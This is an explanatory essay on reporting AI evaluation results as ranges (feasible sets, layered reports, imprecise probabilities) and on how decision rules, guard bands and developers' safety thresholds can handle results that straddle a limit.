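Another reason is that a single number simplifies decisions. Manski accepts this in some cases. Suppose a buyer rates outcomes from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and believes with probability α that the published scores are right. If they are right, the best model leads the next best by L. Compared with simply choosing that model, a full analysis of the uncertainty can raise the expected outcome by at most:

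(1 − α) − α × L

If α is 95% and L is 0.1, the possible gain from further analysis is negative, so it cannot help. If α is 70%, the possible gain is 0.23, which may justify the effort. Single scores can therefore be enough when a buyer has good reason to trust them and one model is clearly ahead.

But someone who treats a number as certain has no reason to collect more information or to hedge. A developer who accepts 85.0% as the truth will not rerun the 60 missing items, and a buyer who accepts a ranking will not try two models side by side. This objection is especially strong for AI benchmarks, where rerunning a few items often costs little.

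A single number can also help people coordinate. The US government needs one population figure per state to allocate seats in the House of Representatives, even though the census contains errors. Manski considers such conventions unavoidable in accounting, but he argues that people can use them without hiding the uncertainty. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what US legislation costs, predicted in 2017 that a health bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It warned that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high estimate. If Congress needs one figure, he suggests using a fixed convention to choose it from that range.

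This solution suits AI benchmarks well. A leaderboard or contract may need a rule, such as counting every missing result as a failure, so that everyone computes the score the same way. A range beside it shows how far the score could be from the model's accuracy.

Private incentives to overstate certainty are harder to counter. Researchers gain attention from strong findings, and an AI developer that tests its own model also wants to sell it. Manski sets such motives aside because they give society no reason to encourage false certainty. These motives may still be the main obstacle to publishing ranges, and better arguments alone are unlikely to remove them.

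### A sample layered report

A layered report gives both the range and the single score. It starts with the range that assumes nothing about the missing results, adds one named assumption per line, and ends with the score. Suppose that in the 1,000-item example, the error log attributes 40 missing results to a network outage and 20 to the time limit:

| Assumption added | Support | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
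| None about the missing results | 850 items right, 90 wrong, 60 with no result | 85.0% to 91.0% |
| The 40 network failures are missing at random | The log shows an outage that affected every run | 88.6% to 90.6% |
| The 20 timed-out items are no easier than the scored ones | Time limits mostly cut off harder items | 88.6% to 90.4% |
| The model would have solved the 20 timed-out items at the same rate as the scored ones | None | 90.4% |

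Each line keeps the assumptions from the lines above it, and the ranges come from the worst-case formula for missing results. Readers can stop at the last line they believe. Here the outage explains most of the narrowing, from six points to two. The last line shows that the single score depends on an unsupported assumption.

The other familiar score, 85.0%, does not appear as a final answer because it would be correct only if the model had failed all 60 missing items, which contradicts the second line. An evaluator can still publish it as the share of items solved when unfinished items count as failures.

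The report should also give the sampling error, which widens the first range to 83.1%–92.5% and turns the final score into an interval from 88.5% to 92.3%. Even the first line assumes that the answer key and the grader are right. If up to 1% of the answers in the key could be wrong, the first range becomes 84% to 92% before sampling error.

A reader who cares about one claim can start with that claim and find the weakest assumption that supports it. For accuracy to be at least 88%, the model must have solved at least 30 of the missing items. Each wrong key could remove one item from the total, so ten wrong keys would raise that minimum to 40. With more than 30 wrong keys, the claim could be false even if the model would have solved all 60 missing items. In econometrics, a breakdown frontier is the boundary between the combinations of assumptions that support a claim and those that do not.

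### Objections to publishing ranges

Ranges can be too wide to use. In 1954, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that missing survey answers could cause. By 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran thought the resulting values were too large to be useful. Similarly, if a language model grades the outputs and nobody has checked its grading, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which is too wide a range to help anyone choose a model. But the range does show the evaluator that some outputs need to be checked by hand, which a score of 85% from the same grader would not.

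A related complaint is that researchers should report the strongest conclusion their evidence supports, not the weakest. This criticism is fair when a report gives only the widest range, but a layered report avoids it by also giving the stronger conclusions and the assumptions they depend on.

Leaderboards also need an order, but they can show ties. Neuhof and Benjamini argue for publishing confidence intervals for ranks rather than for scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gives each model's score a 95% confidence interval and reports how many models it cannot distinguish from the leader. It also counts the pairs of neighbouring models whose intervals do not overlap, though this count can miss differences that a paired comparison would show. The intervals cover only sampling error, so wrong answer keys or missing results could make more rankings uncertain.

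Developers may quote whichever end of a range suits them, such as 91% in an advertisement and 85% in a safety report. They can also get a single score that suits them by choosing how to count missing results, which readers are less likely to notice. Fixing the rules in advance limits both practices. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a reporting framework for language models in high-stakes uses, asks evaluators to set minimum scores before they see any results. In the paper's own example, nobody had set them. The card records this omission, and the paper notes that the system would have failed two criteria under a uniform minimum of 0.80.

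### How people interpret a range

A feasible set does not show which of its values are more likely, but readers often assume an answer. In three studies, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), *At Home on the Range?*, found that people vary widely in how they interpret numerical ranges. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people who saw a range with no further information were split fairly evenly between thinking every value was equally likely and thinking the middle values were more likely. A few thought the extremes were more likely.

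Adding a best estimate and a confidence level made people less inclined to see all values in a range as equally likely. But a best estimate for a feasible set would require another assumption. The evaluator can instead say that the data give no basis for preferring any value in the range. Readers who take the midpoint anyway may not be far off, since it is at most three points from the true value in the 1,000-item example.

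Taking the upper end of a range could cause an error twice as large as taking the midpoint. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* describes research in which people considered the upper limit of a risk estimate the most reliable figure. People may not treat an accuracy range the same way, because the upper limit is the cautious choice for a risk but not for accuracy.

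*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motivations and worldviews also influenced which values in a range they considered likely. The effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. A model's supporters and critics could similarly read the same range in opposite ways unless the report explains how to interpret it.

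### Experiments on trust

Publishing a range might also make readers trust the result less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 participants. In the first, people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

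Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, either alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a sentence about uncertainty. The table shows the change in trust relative to the estimate alone, in standard deviations:

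| Study | What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | Estimate and range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Estimate and range | −0.11 | Not significant |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Estimate and a sentence about uncertainty | −0.19 | −0.09 |

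Ranges reduced trust in the number only slightly, and less than vague warnings did. The effect was also small outside the laboratory, in a test with 1,531 readers on the BBC News website. Those who saw an unemployment rate of 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1% considered the figure less certain than readers who saw no range, but they did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less.

In one experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, a range with a central estimate did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a range without one reduced it by about a third of a standard deviation. This supports showing the single score beside the feasible set, as a layered report does, provided that readers can see the assumptions behind the score.

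In another experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the width with. Readers of a benchmark report might likewise miss the difference between a range of 6 points and one of 20. An evaluator could help by comparing the width with the gap between leading models' scores.

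Other studies are less reassuring. In one cited by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In their own second study, with 2,309 people in the UK, adding a range to current or forecast deaths made no significant difference to trust. Earlier research on environmental health risks also gave mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study in which about a third of participants thought discussing a range made the government seem less competent.

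The two main papers tested how members of the public respond to official statistics, and people may react differently to a company's claims about its own model. Participants rated their trust but did not have to use the range to make a decision. The results therefore weaken the argument that ranges destroy trust, but they do not show that ranges would help buyers or regulators make better decisions.

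### What reporting standards ask for

Published evaluations often omit even sampling error. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed tests of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 sets of results gave only single estimates. It also found no standard for reporting uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under its checklist, evaluators should report measures of uncertainty and the number of runs, which mainly concern sampling error. They should also report how closely human graders agreed, whether anyone compared an automated grader with people or other graders, how results changed under other test conditions, and what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. This information could help an evaluator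 compute a range that accounts for grader errors or weak elicitation, but the checklist does not include one.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines published results from 30 organizations into standard records. Under its reporting framework, evaluators are asked to name the sources of uncertainty they considered, including sampling, measurement, elicitation and the grader. This list covers more than sampling error, but naming a source does not show how much it could change the score. Evaluators can omit information, and the system shows readers what is missing. It also flags results that differ by more than 5% between reporting organizations, but does not check whether sampling error could explain the difference.

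Much of the information needed to compute ranges is missing from the public record. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions because they had little time for technical detail. A report could meet that need by putting the range and the main assumption first and the full table below.

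*MERCI Cards* recommends recording what was wrong with the measurement. It also places a reliability figure beside the evaluator's interpretation, so that later readers can disagree. Its purpose is close to that of a layered report, but it does not require bounds.

In the 1,000-item example, an evaluator could meet STREAM's request for uncertainty measures by reporting a score of 85.0%, plus or minus 2.2 points, from one run. The checklist asks for the number of items but not for how many items have no result. If evaluators also reported that count and the reason for each missing result, readers could work out the first two lines of the sample report.

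## Choosing an action when only a range is known

A correct and clearly explained range can still leave a reader unsure what to do. Suppose a developer has to decide whether to restrict a new model. Restricting it would deprive users of 1 unit of benefit. If the developer releases it instead, someone will try to use it for a crime that would do 3 units of harm, and the attempt will succeed with probability x. The expected harm from release is therefore 3x, so release is better only if x is below one third. The evaluation narrows x only to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the developer can't tell from it which choice is better.

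When the best action depends on which value in the feasible set is true, Manski calls the situation ambiguity, a term he takes from Daniel Ellsberg.

### Sets of probabilities

Standard decision theory needs one probability for each outcome. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* developed a theory that works with a set of probabilities instead. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value in the set, and the upper probability is the largest. Costs and benefits have lower and upper expectations in the same way. In the example, the set contains every x from 0.1 to 0.5, so the expected cost of release ranges from 0.3 to 1.5.

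The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion. Averaging those opinions into a single number can produce a forecast that no member accepts. Suppose one expert gives each of two safeguards a 1/3 chance of failing, another gives each a 2/3 chance, and both think the failures are independent. Their estimates of the chance that both safeguards fail are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 27.8%. But the average chance of each safeguard failing is 1/2, so if the failures were independent, both would fail 25% of the time. The averaged forecast therefore implies that the failures are correlated, which neither expert believes.

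Machine-learning researchers build such sets from several trained models. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (González-García, Chau and colleagues, 2026) defines the lower probability of a label as the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it.

Critics ask how someone who cannot justify one exact probability can justify two exact limits. This objection is serious when the limits come from judgment, but less so for a feasible set, whose limits follow from the data and the stated assumptions.

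### The imprecise Dirichlet model

In 1996, Walley applied sets of probabilities to a common problem, estimating a success rate from a limited number of trials. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs before seeing the data. A simple prior for a success rate has two parts, a guess t and a weight s, which is the number of trials the guess is worth. After a successes in n trials, the estimate is (a + st)/(n + s). Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model keeps s fixed and lets t take every value between 0 and 1:

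lower probability = a/(n + s)

upper probability = (a + s)/(n + s)

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 4 of 50 trials. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) interprets s as a number of additional trials with unknown results. If s is 2, the probability that the model succeeds on the next trial lies between 4/52 (7.7%) and 6/52 (11.5%). The lower figure counts both additional trials as failures, and the upper figure counts both as successes.

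This range is much narrower than the usual 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 50 trials, which runs from about 3% to 19%. The Dirichlet range shows only how much the estimate depends on the prior guess, and leaves out the uncertainty that would remain even if everyone agreed on that guess.

The value of s controls how quickly the range narrows, and the choice is disputed. With s = 1, the same data give 7.8% to 9.8%, and with s = 10 they give 6.7% to 23.3%. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. Bernard gives an argument for at least 1 when there are two possible outcomes, because the results then cover those from standard significance tests and from several priors meant to express ignorance. Other arguments favour 2 when there are many possible outcomes. Bernard described the problem as "not settled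 yet".

The choice of s matters most when a test finds no successes, as often happens in tests for dangerous capabilities. With no successes in 50 trials, the upper probability is 3.8% if s is 2 and 16.7% if s is 10. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns equipment failures, argues that s = 2 moves the estimate towards zero too fast in such cases. It proposes instead using a range of values for s and setting prior limits on the rate. The result is less precise when the observed rate falls outside those limits, so the analyst can see that the data and the prior conflict.

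Questions about very rare events can also remain unresolved after many trials. Suppose an evaluator sees no successes in 100 trials and asks how probable it is that the true success rate is at most 0.1%. Even with s = 1, the range for that probability is about 90 percentage points wide, because 100 trials provide little information about an event that might happen once in a thousand trials.

All of these ranges would eventually shrink with more trials, whereas a feasible set would not. If a model succeeds in 4 of 52 trials and 2 of the 52 have no result, the worst-case range is also 4/52 to 6/52. The table shows what happens as the test grows and the same share of results goes missing:

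| Trials with a result | Successes | Dirichlet range with s = 2 | Trials with no result | Feasible set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 7.7% to 11.5% | 2 | 7.7% to 11.5% |
| 500 | 40 | 8.0% to 8.4% | 20 | 7.7% to 11.5% |
| 5,000 | 400 | 8.00% to 8.04% | 200 | 7.7% to 11.5% |

The Dirichlet range adds two imaginary trials whatever the size of the test, so real trials soon outweigh them. The number of missing results, however, grows with the test.

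Allowing every possible prior instead of fixing s would prevent learning from evidence, even though it might seem more cautious. The set would include priors that give a hypothesis a probability of 0% and priors that give it 100%. No evidence can change either, so the range would stay at 0 to 100%, which philosophers call belief inertia. The imprecise Dirichlet model also starts at 0 to 100% for the next trial. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) explains that the model can still reach informative conclusions because its priors do not allow every possible belief about the underlying rate.

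### The case for a single prior

A Bayesian can object that none of this is necessary, since a single prior is enough to choose an action. If the developer considers every x between 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely, the expected value of x is 0.3. Release then has an expected loss of 0.9, which is less than the loss from restriction, so the developer should release the model.

The usual defence of choosing one prior is that its influence fades as data accumulate. Suppose one analyst guesses that a model's accuracy is 90%, another guesses 10%, and each gives the guess the weight of 10 questions. Their estimates are 85.0% and 84.3% after the model answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both round to 85.0% after it answers 85,000 of 100,000 correctly.

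That defence fails when results are missing. In the example with 60 missing items, the data contain no information about q, the share of those items that the model would have solved. Suppose an optimist's prior for q is proportional to q⁸, which has a mean of 90%, and a sceptic's is proportional to (1 − q)⁸, which has a mean of 10%. Even with unlimited items, if 6% of results are still missing, the optimist's 95% interval for accuracy is 89.0% to 91.0% and the sceptic's is 85.0% to 87.0%. The optimist is 99.8% sure that accuracy is above 88%, and the sceptic is equally sure that it is below.

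Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove a general version of this result. In large samples, the standard Bayesian intervals leave out part of the estimated feasible set, while confidence sets extend beyond its ends. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, trace the disagreement to an "unrevisable prior", the part of the prior that data can never change. In the example, that is the prior for q. They propose keeping one prior for whatever the data can inform, allowing every prior for the rest, and reporting the range of conclusions. With unlimited items, that range is again 85% to 91%.

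The Bayesian can reasonably reply that allowing every prior for q means allowing the belief that the model would certainly have failed all 60 items, which may be absurd given the error logs. *Estimation under Ambiguity* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig, 2019) agrees that allowing every prior can misrepresent what a researcher knows, just as a single prior can, and proposes a method between the two. For example, an evaluator might accept any prior that puts the expected value of q between 70% and 95%. Expected accuracy would then lie between 89.2% and 90.7%.

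The prior also cannot distort the results much when the feasible set is narrow. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) estimated how oil markets respond to a supply shock and found that allowing many priors gave intervals similar to those from a single prior. It also cites other applications in which the prior supplied much of the apparent information. Even then, the data rule out values outside the feasible set. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* shows that, for a broad class of problems, the posterior probability of such values falls towards zero exponentially fast as the sample grows.

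The developer must also decide whether to release the model. If the aim is to minimise expected loss, releasing it makes sense only if the expected value of x is at most one third, and stating a prior makes that judgment visible. This is a good argument for using a prior the developer can defend, but a weaker one for using a prior made up only to get an answer, because the data could not correct it.

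### When new evidence widens the range

Sets of probabilities have a strange property called dilation, in which a range becomes wider whatever the new evidence is. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, and the evaluator knows it gets half of such questions right. A second model, whose accuracy g is completely unknown, answers the same question, and its errors are independent of the first model's.

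If the two answers agree, either both are right or both are wrong, and the probability that the first model is right is g. If they disagree, only one is right, and that probability is 1 − g. Since g could be anything, the evaluator's probability widens from exactly 50% to a range of 0 to 100% in both cases. The philosopher Roger White popularized a similar puzzle about a painted coin in 2010. He argued that someone who knows what range tomorrow's evidence will produce should already hold that range today.

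One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, is that the range omits part of what the evaluator believes. The probability equals g after agreement and 1 − g after disagreement. If the evaluator later learns that the second model is 80% accurate, the probability becomes 80% after agreement and 20% after disagreement, so the two beliefs were different even though their ranges were the same.

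Dilation can still lead to poor decisions. Suppose that using the first model's answer gains 3 if it is right and loses 2 if it is wrong. Before comparing it with the second model's, the evaluator expects to gain 0.5. Afterwards, the expected result could be anything from a loss of 2 to a gain of 3. Someone who guards against the worst case would then refuse to use the answer, whichever way the comparison came out, and would have done better without the comparison. This appears to conflict with Good's Principle, as Pedersen and Wheeler call it in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, which says that one should always wait for relevant evidence if it is free.

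The evaluator can avoid the loss by choosing a plan before seeing the comparison. The plan "use the answer either way" has an expected gain of 0.5 whatever g is. Finding out more about g also helps. If g is between 60% and 90%, agreement raises the probability into that range, and disagreement lowers it to between 10% and 40%.

Changing the rule for updating beliefs is less attractive. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that some alternative rules can narrow the range whatever the evidence, the opposite of dilation. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion occur in a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not a reason to reject sets of probabilities in particular.

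### Three decision rules

A developer who does not want to choose a prior can use a rule that needs only the range. One common rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Another is to choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the action's loss minus the loss of the best action for the true value of x.

| Action | Cost if x = 0.1 | Cost if x = 0.5 | Worst cost | Regret if x = 0.1 | Regret if x = 0.5 | Worst regret |
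|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Release | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A developer who minimises the worst loss restricts the model, because the worst loss is 1 for restricting and 1.5 for releasing. A developer who minimises the worst regret releases it, because the worst regret is 0.5 for releasing and 0.7 for restricting. The third rule eliminates an action only if it is dominated, meaning that another action has no greater loss at any value in the range and a smaller loss at some. It eliminates neither action here, because releasing has the smaller loss at the bottom of the range and restricting has the smaller loss at the top.

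The main objection to minimising the worst cost is that it considers only the worst case. If x lies between 0.01 and 0.34, release costs between 0.03 and 1.02, and the developer would still restrict the model. That gives up a possible saving of 0.97 to avoid a possible extra cost of 0.02. The rule is easier to defend when the worst outcome would be irreversible, although giving that outcome a high enough cost would also change which action the regret rule selects.

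Manski prefers to minimise the worst regret because the chosen action is then never far from the best one, whatever the truth is. However, the choice can depend on an option that the developer rejects. Suppose the developer could also give the model only to security teams, at a cost that falls steadily from 1.3 if x is 0.1 to 0.6 if x is 0.5, because a more capable model is more useful to them. The worst regret of release is now 0.9, since the lowest cost at x = 0.5 is 0.6 instead of 1. The worst regret is 1.0 for the new option and still 0.7 for restriction, so the developer now chooses restriction instead of release.

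Eliminating only dominated actions avoids both problems, but it often leaves the decision open, and slightly improving one action may not settle it. For example, if the loss from restriction were 0.9 instead of 1, neither action would dominate the other. Defenders of this rule say it correctly shows that the evidence does not settle the matter, but the developer still has to choose.

The rule can also permit a series of choices that is clearly bad as a whole. The philosopher Adam Elga described two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so someone who considers them one at a time may refuse both. Someone who considers them together would see that taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so related decisions are best made as a single plan.

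### Allowing for sampling error

The ends of the range are themselves estimates. Confidence sets account for this, but the rules described so far do not. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) uses probabilities for the uncertainty that data can reduce, and the worst case for values that the data cannot tell apart. Suppose the upper end of the range for x is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. If it is 0.3, release is always the better choice and has no regret. If it is 0.7, the worst regret from releasing is 1.1. The average is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.5 calculated from a single estimate of 0.5 for the upper end.

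Ignoring uncertainty in the estimates can lead to worse decisions even when there is no feasible set. In simulations of interest-rate decisions, Kitagawa and Martinalli compared a Bayesian rule with one that treated estimates as exact. The second rule's median expected regret was almost eight times the Bayesian rule's when each policy change came as a surprise, and three times when the central bank announced its plans in advance.

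### Paying for evidence and releasing in part

The developer may also be able to gather more evidence before deciding, much as an evaluator can measure just the cases that a benchmark leaves unsettled. The new evidence has to be of a different kind, not a rerun of the same test. If a new test would reveal x exactly at a cost of c, including any cost of delay, the developer would then choose the better action, and the only regret would be c.

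Under the regret rule, the test is worth buying if it costs less than 0.5, the worst regret of releasing the model without it. A Bayesian who considers all values of x equally likely would pay at most about 0.10, because the test would lower the expected cost from 0.90 to 0.80. A developer who minimises the worst cost would pay nothing, because if x were 0.5, the developer would restrict the model anyway and the total cost would be 1 + c, which is worse than restricting it immediately. The worst-cost rule can therefore discourage tests that would settle the question, which is another serious objection to it.

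A test can be useful without revealing x exactly. Suppose a cheaper test shows only whether x is above or below 0.3. If x is below 0.3, the loss from release is less than 0.9, and release is clearly better than restriction. If x is above 0.3, restriction has a regret of at most 0.1. The worst-case regret is therefore 0.1 plus the cost of the test.

Partial release is another way to reduce the worst regret. Manski derives the best share for a choice between two actions. Here it is the worst regret of restriction divided by the sum of the two worst regrets:

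share of users who receive the model = 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 58%

If x is 0.1, withholding the model from 42% of users produces a regret of 0.42 × 0.7, or 0.29. If x is 0.5, releasing it to the other 58% produces a regret of 0.58 × 0.5, also 0.29. The worst regret is therefore 0.29, well below the 0.5 of full release. Minimising the worst loss would still mean full restriction.

The calculation assumes that giving the model to 58% of users creates 58% of the harm expected from full release. That assumption fails if a criminal can borrow someone else's access, and partial release is impossible if the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Manski also acknowledges the ethical objection that partial release treats people in the same position differently. If the developer selects users at random, everyone has the same chance of getting access, even though only some people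 get it.

Manski's examples come mainly from medicine, where dividing patients between treatments also shows which treatment works better. He proposes repeating the calculation for each new group of patients as results arrive. A developer could do the same with each new group of users if it can detect misuse and withdraw access.

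## Safety thresholds and results that straddle them

Safety policies usually set a threshold in advance and require stronger safeguards for any model that reaches it, rather than calculating losses and regrets anew for each release. This rule is easy to apply to a single score, but a range of possible scores can include values both above and below the threshold.

Suppose a policy treats a dangerous capability as absent if a model succeeds on fewer than 20% of a certain class of tasks. A developer tests the model on 200 of them. It solves 28 and fails 162, and the other 10 crash. Counting the crashes as failures gives a score of 14%. The model might have solved all ten, so the feasible set runs from 14% to 19%. The 200 tasks are only a sample of the class, and allowing for sampling error raises the upper end to a one-sided 95% limit of:

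19% + 1.645 × √(0.19 × 0.81/200) = 23.6%

The same allowance at the lower end gives 10.0%. Whether the model passes depends on which figure the developer compares with 20%:

| Figure | Value | Below 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| Score, counting crashes as failures | 14.0% | Yes |
| Score, leaving out the crashes | 14.7% | Yes |
| Score plus sampling error, counting crashes as failures | 18.0% | Yes |
| Upper end of the feasible set | 19.0% | Yes |
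| Upper end of the feasible set plus sampling error | 23.6% | No |

Neither the crashes nor sampling error alone would change the verdict, but together they do. A developer who published an ordinary confidence interval could clear this model in good faith. If the policy covered only these 200 tasks and not the wider class, the model would pass even with all ten crashed tasks counted as solved, ignoring any variation between runs.

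### Four possible rules

A policy can require the developer to act on the score, the upper limit or the lower limit. Acting on the score clears this model. Acting on the upper limit means clearing a model only if that limit is below 20%, which holds this model back. This rule resembles minimising the worst loss. Acting on the lower limit means requiring safeguards only if that limit is at least 20%. Here it is 10%, so the developer could release the model without safeguards.

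The remaining option is to add a third verdict. The capability is absent if the upper limit is below 20% and present if the lower limit is at least 20%. Otherwise it is undetermined, and the developer has to test further. This model's result is undetermined, since its limits are 10.0% and 23.6%.

Rerunning the ten crashed tasks would probably settle this case. If the model solves no more than three of them, its total is at most 31 out of 200 and the upper limit is at most 19.7%, below the 20% threshold. That outcome has about a 95% chance if the crashes had nothing to do with the tasks' difficulty. The developer could add new tasks instead, but if 5% of tasks kept crashing and the model kept solving 14%, it would need more than 4,100 tasks in total to bring the upper limit below the threshold.

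An "undetermined" verdict also needs a rule for what the developer may do until the new results arrive. If the developer can release the model in the meantime, the verdict has the same immediate effect as acting on the single score. If the developer has to apply safeguards first, the effect is the same as acting on the upper end of the feasible set, except that the developer must also keep testing.

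### Which end is protective

For a dangerous capability, the upper end of the range is the safer one to use, because the error to avoid is treating a capable model as harmless. For a safeguard, the lower end is safer. Suppose a policy requires a filter to stop at least 95% of attacks. In 1,000 simulated attacks, the filter stops 955 and lets 15 through, and the other 30 produce no result. The filter's success rate is between 95.5% and 98.5%, but allowing for sampling error reduces the lower end to 94.4%, so the test has not shown that the filter meets the requirement.

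Calling either end "protective" assumes that restricting a model is the safe choice. That is less clear in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help people repair them. A policy may still use the upper end there, but it should account for the harm attackers do while defenders wait for access.

### Guard bands in measurement standards

Laboratories face the same problem when they check whether a product meets a legal limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (International Organization of Legal Metrology, 2012), a guide by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology known as JCGM 106, separates the limit on the true value from the acceptance limit on the measured value. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band.

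Under the simplest rule, which has no guard band, the laboratory accepts a product if the measured value is within the legal limit, and the producer and the customer share the consequences of mistakes. When the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%. Users of this rule therefore usually require the measurement to be precise. In one legal metrology example, the uncertainty of the check must be no more than a third of the error the law permits in the instrument being checked.

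Guarded acceptance sets the acceptance limit stricter than the legal limit, commonly by two standard uncertainties. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an accepted product then has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the legal limit.

Guarded rejection moves the acceptance limit the other way, when an authority wants clear evidence before penalising someone. The guide's example is a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only for a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more.

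In the 200-task example, if the guard band covered only sampling error, the developer would clear a model that solved at most 31 tasks, or 15.5%. But ten tasks crashed, and the developer has to assume that the model could have solved those too, so the acceptance limit falls to 21 tasks, or 10.5%. The model's score of 14% is above that limit and inside the guard band.

That second step goes beyond JCGM 106, which assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it recognises. Nobody knows the right correction for ten crashed tasks. The developer can widen the band to cover the worst case, but it needs a further assumption about the crashes to calculate the probability that a cleared model is really above 20%.

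ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), an international standard on conformity testing, recommends testing in two stages. A second stage reduces the risk of failing to approve a product that only just meets the requirement. The standard allows an inconclusive result but gives no rules for acting on one, so whoever writes the policy has to choose an interim rule.

ISO also advises keeping measurement uncertainty out of the limit itself, which is good advice for AI policies. Suppose policymakers believe that 20% is the dangerous level but set the limit at 12% to leave room for error. The margin is then the same for an imprecise test as for a precise one, and readers cannot tell how much the limit was lowered to allow for error. If the policy instead publishes 20% and a rule for setting the guard band, the band can shrink as testing improves.

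### What current policies require

The leading developers' policies mostly describe their thresholds in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers across the industry provide a "strong argument" that the risk is contained.

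A threshold's wording affects how a developer should treat doubt, even when it contains no numbers. The policy's threshold for misaligned systems applies once it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A developer who cannot rule this out has reached the threshold, which amounts to acting on the upper end of the feasible set. The weapons threshold does not include "plausible" or a similar word, so the policy leaves open what to do when the evidence is mixed.

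Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained something closer to a guard band. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model with standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not define that distance in numbers. An older version used a numerical buffer based on a sixfold increase in scale. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence.

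OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs such safeguards during development, so a doubtful result can affect a model that OpenAI does not plan to release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the basis of its approach, alongside a new document on legal requirements in California and the European Union.

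The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set an alert threshold for its evaluations, meant to warn that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing. A policy needs this kind of margin to cover growth in capability between tests, and a guard band to cover error in the test itself.

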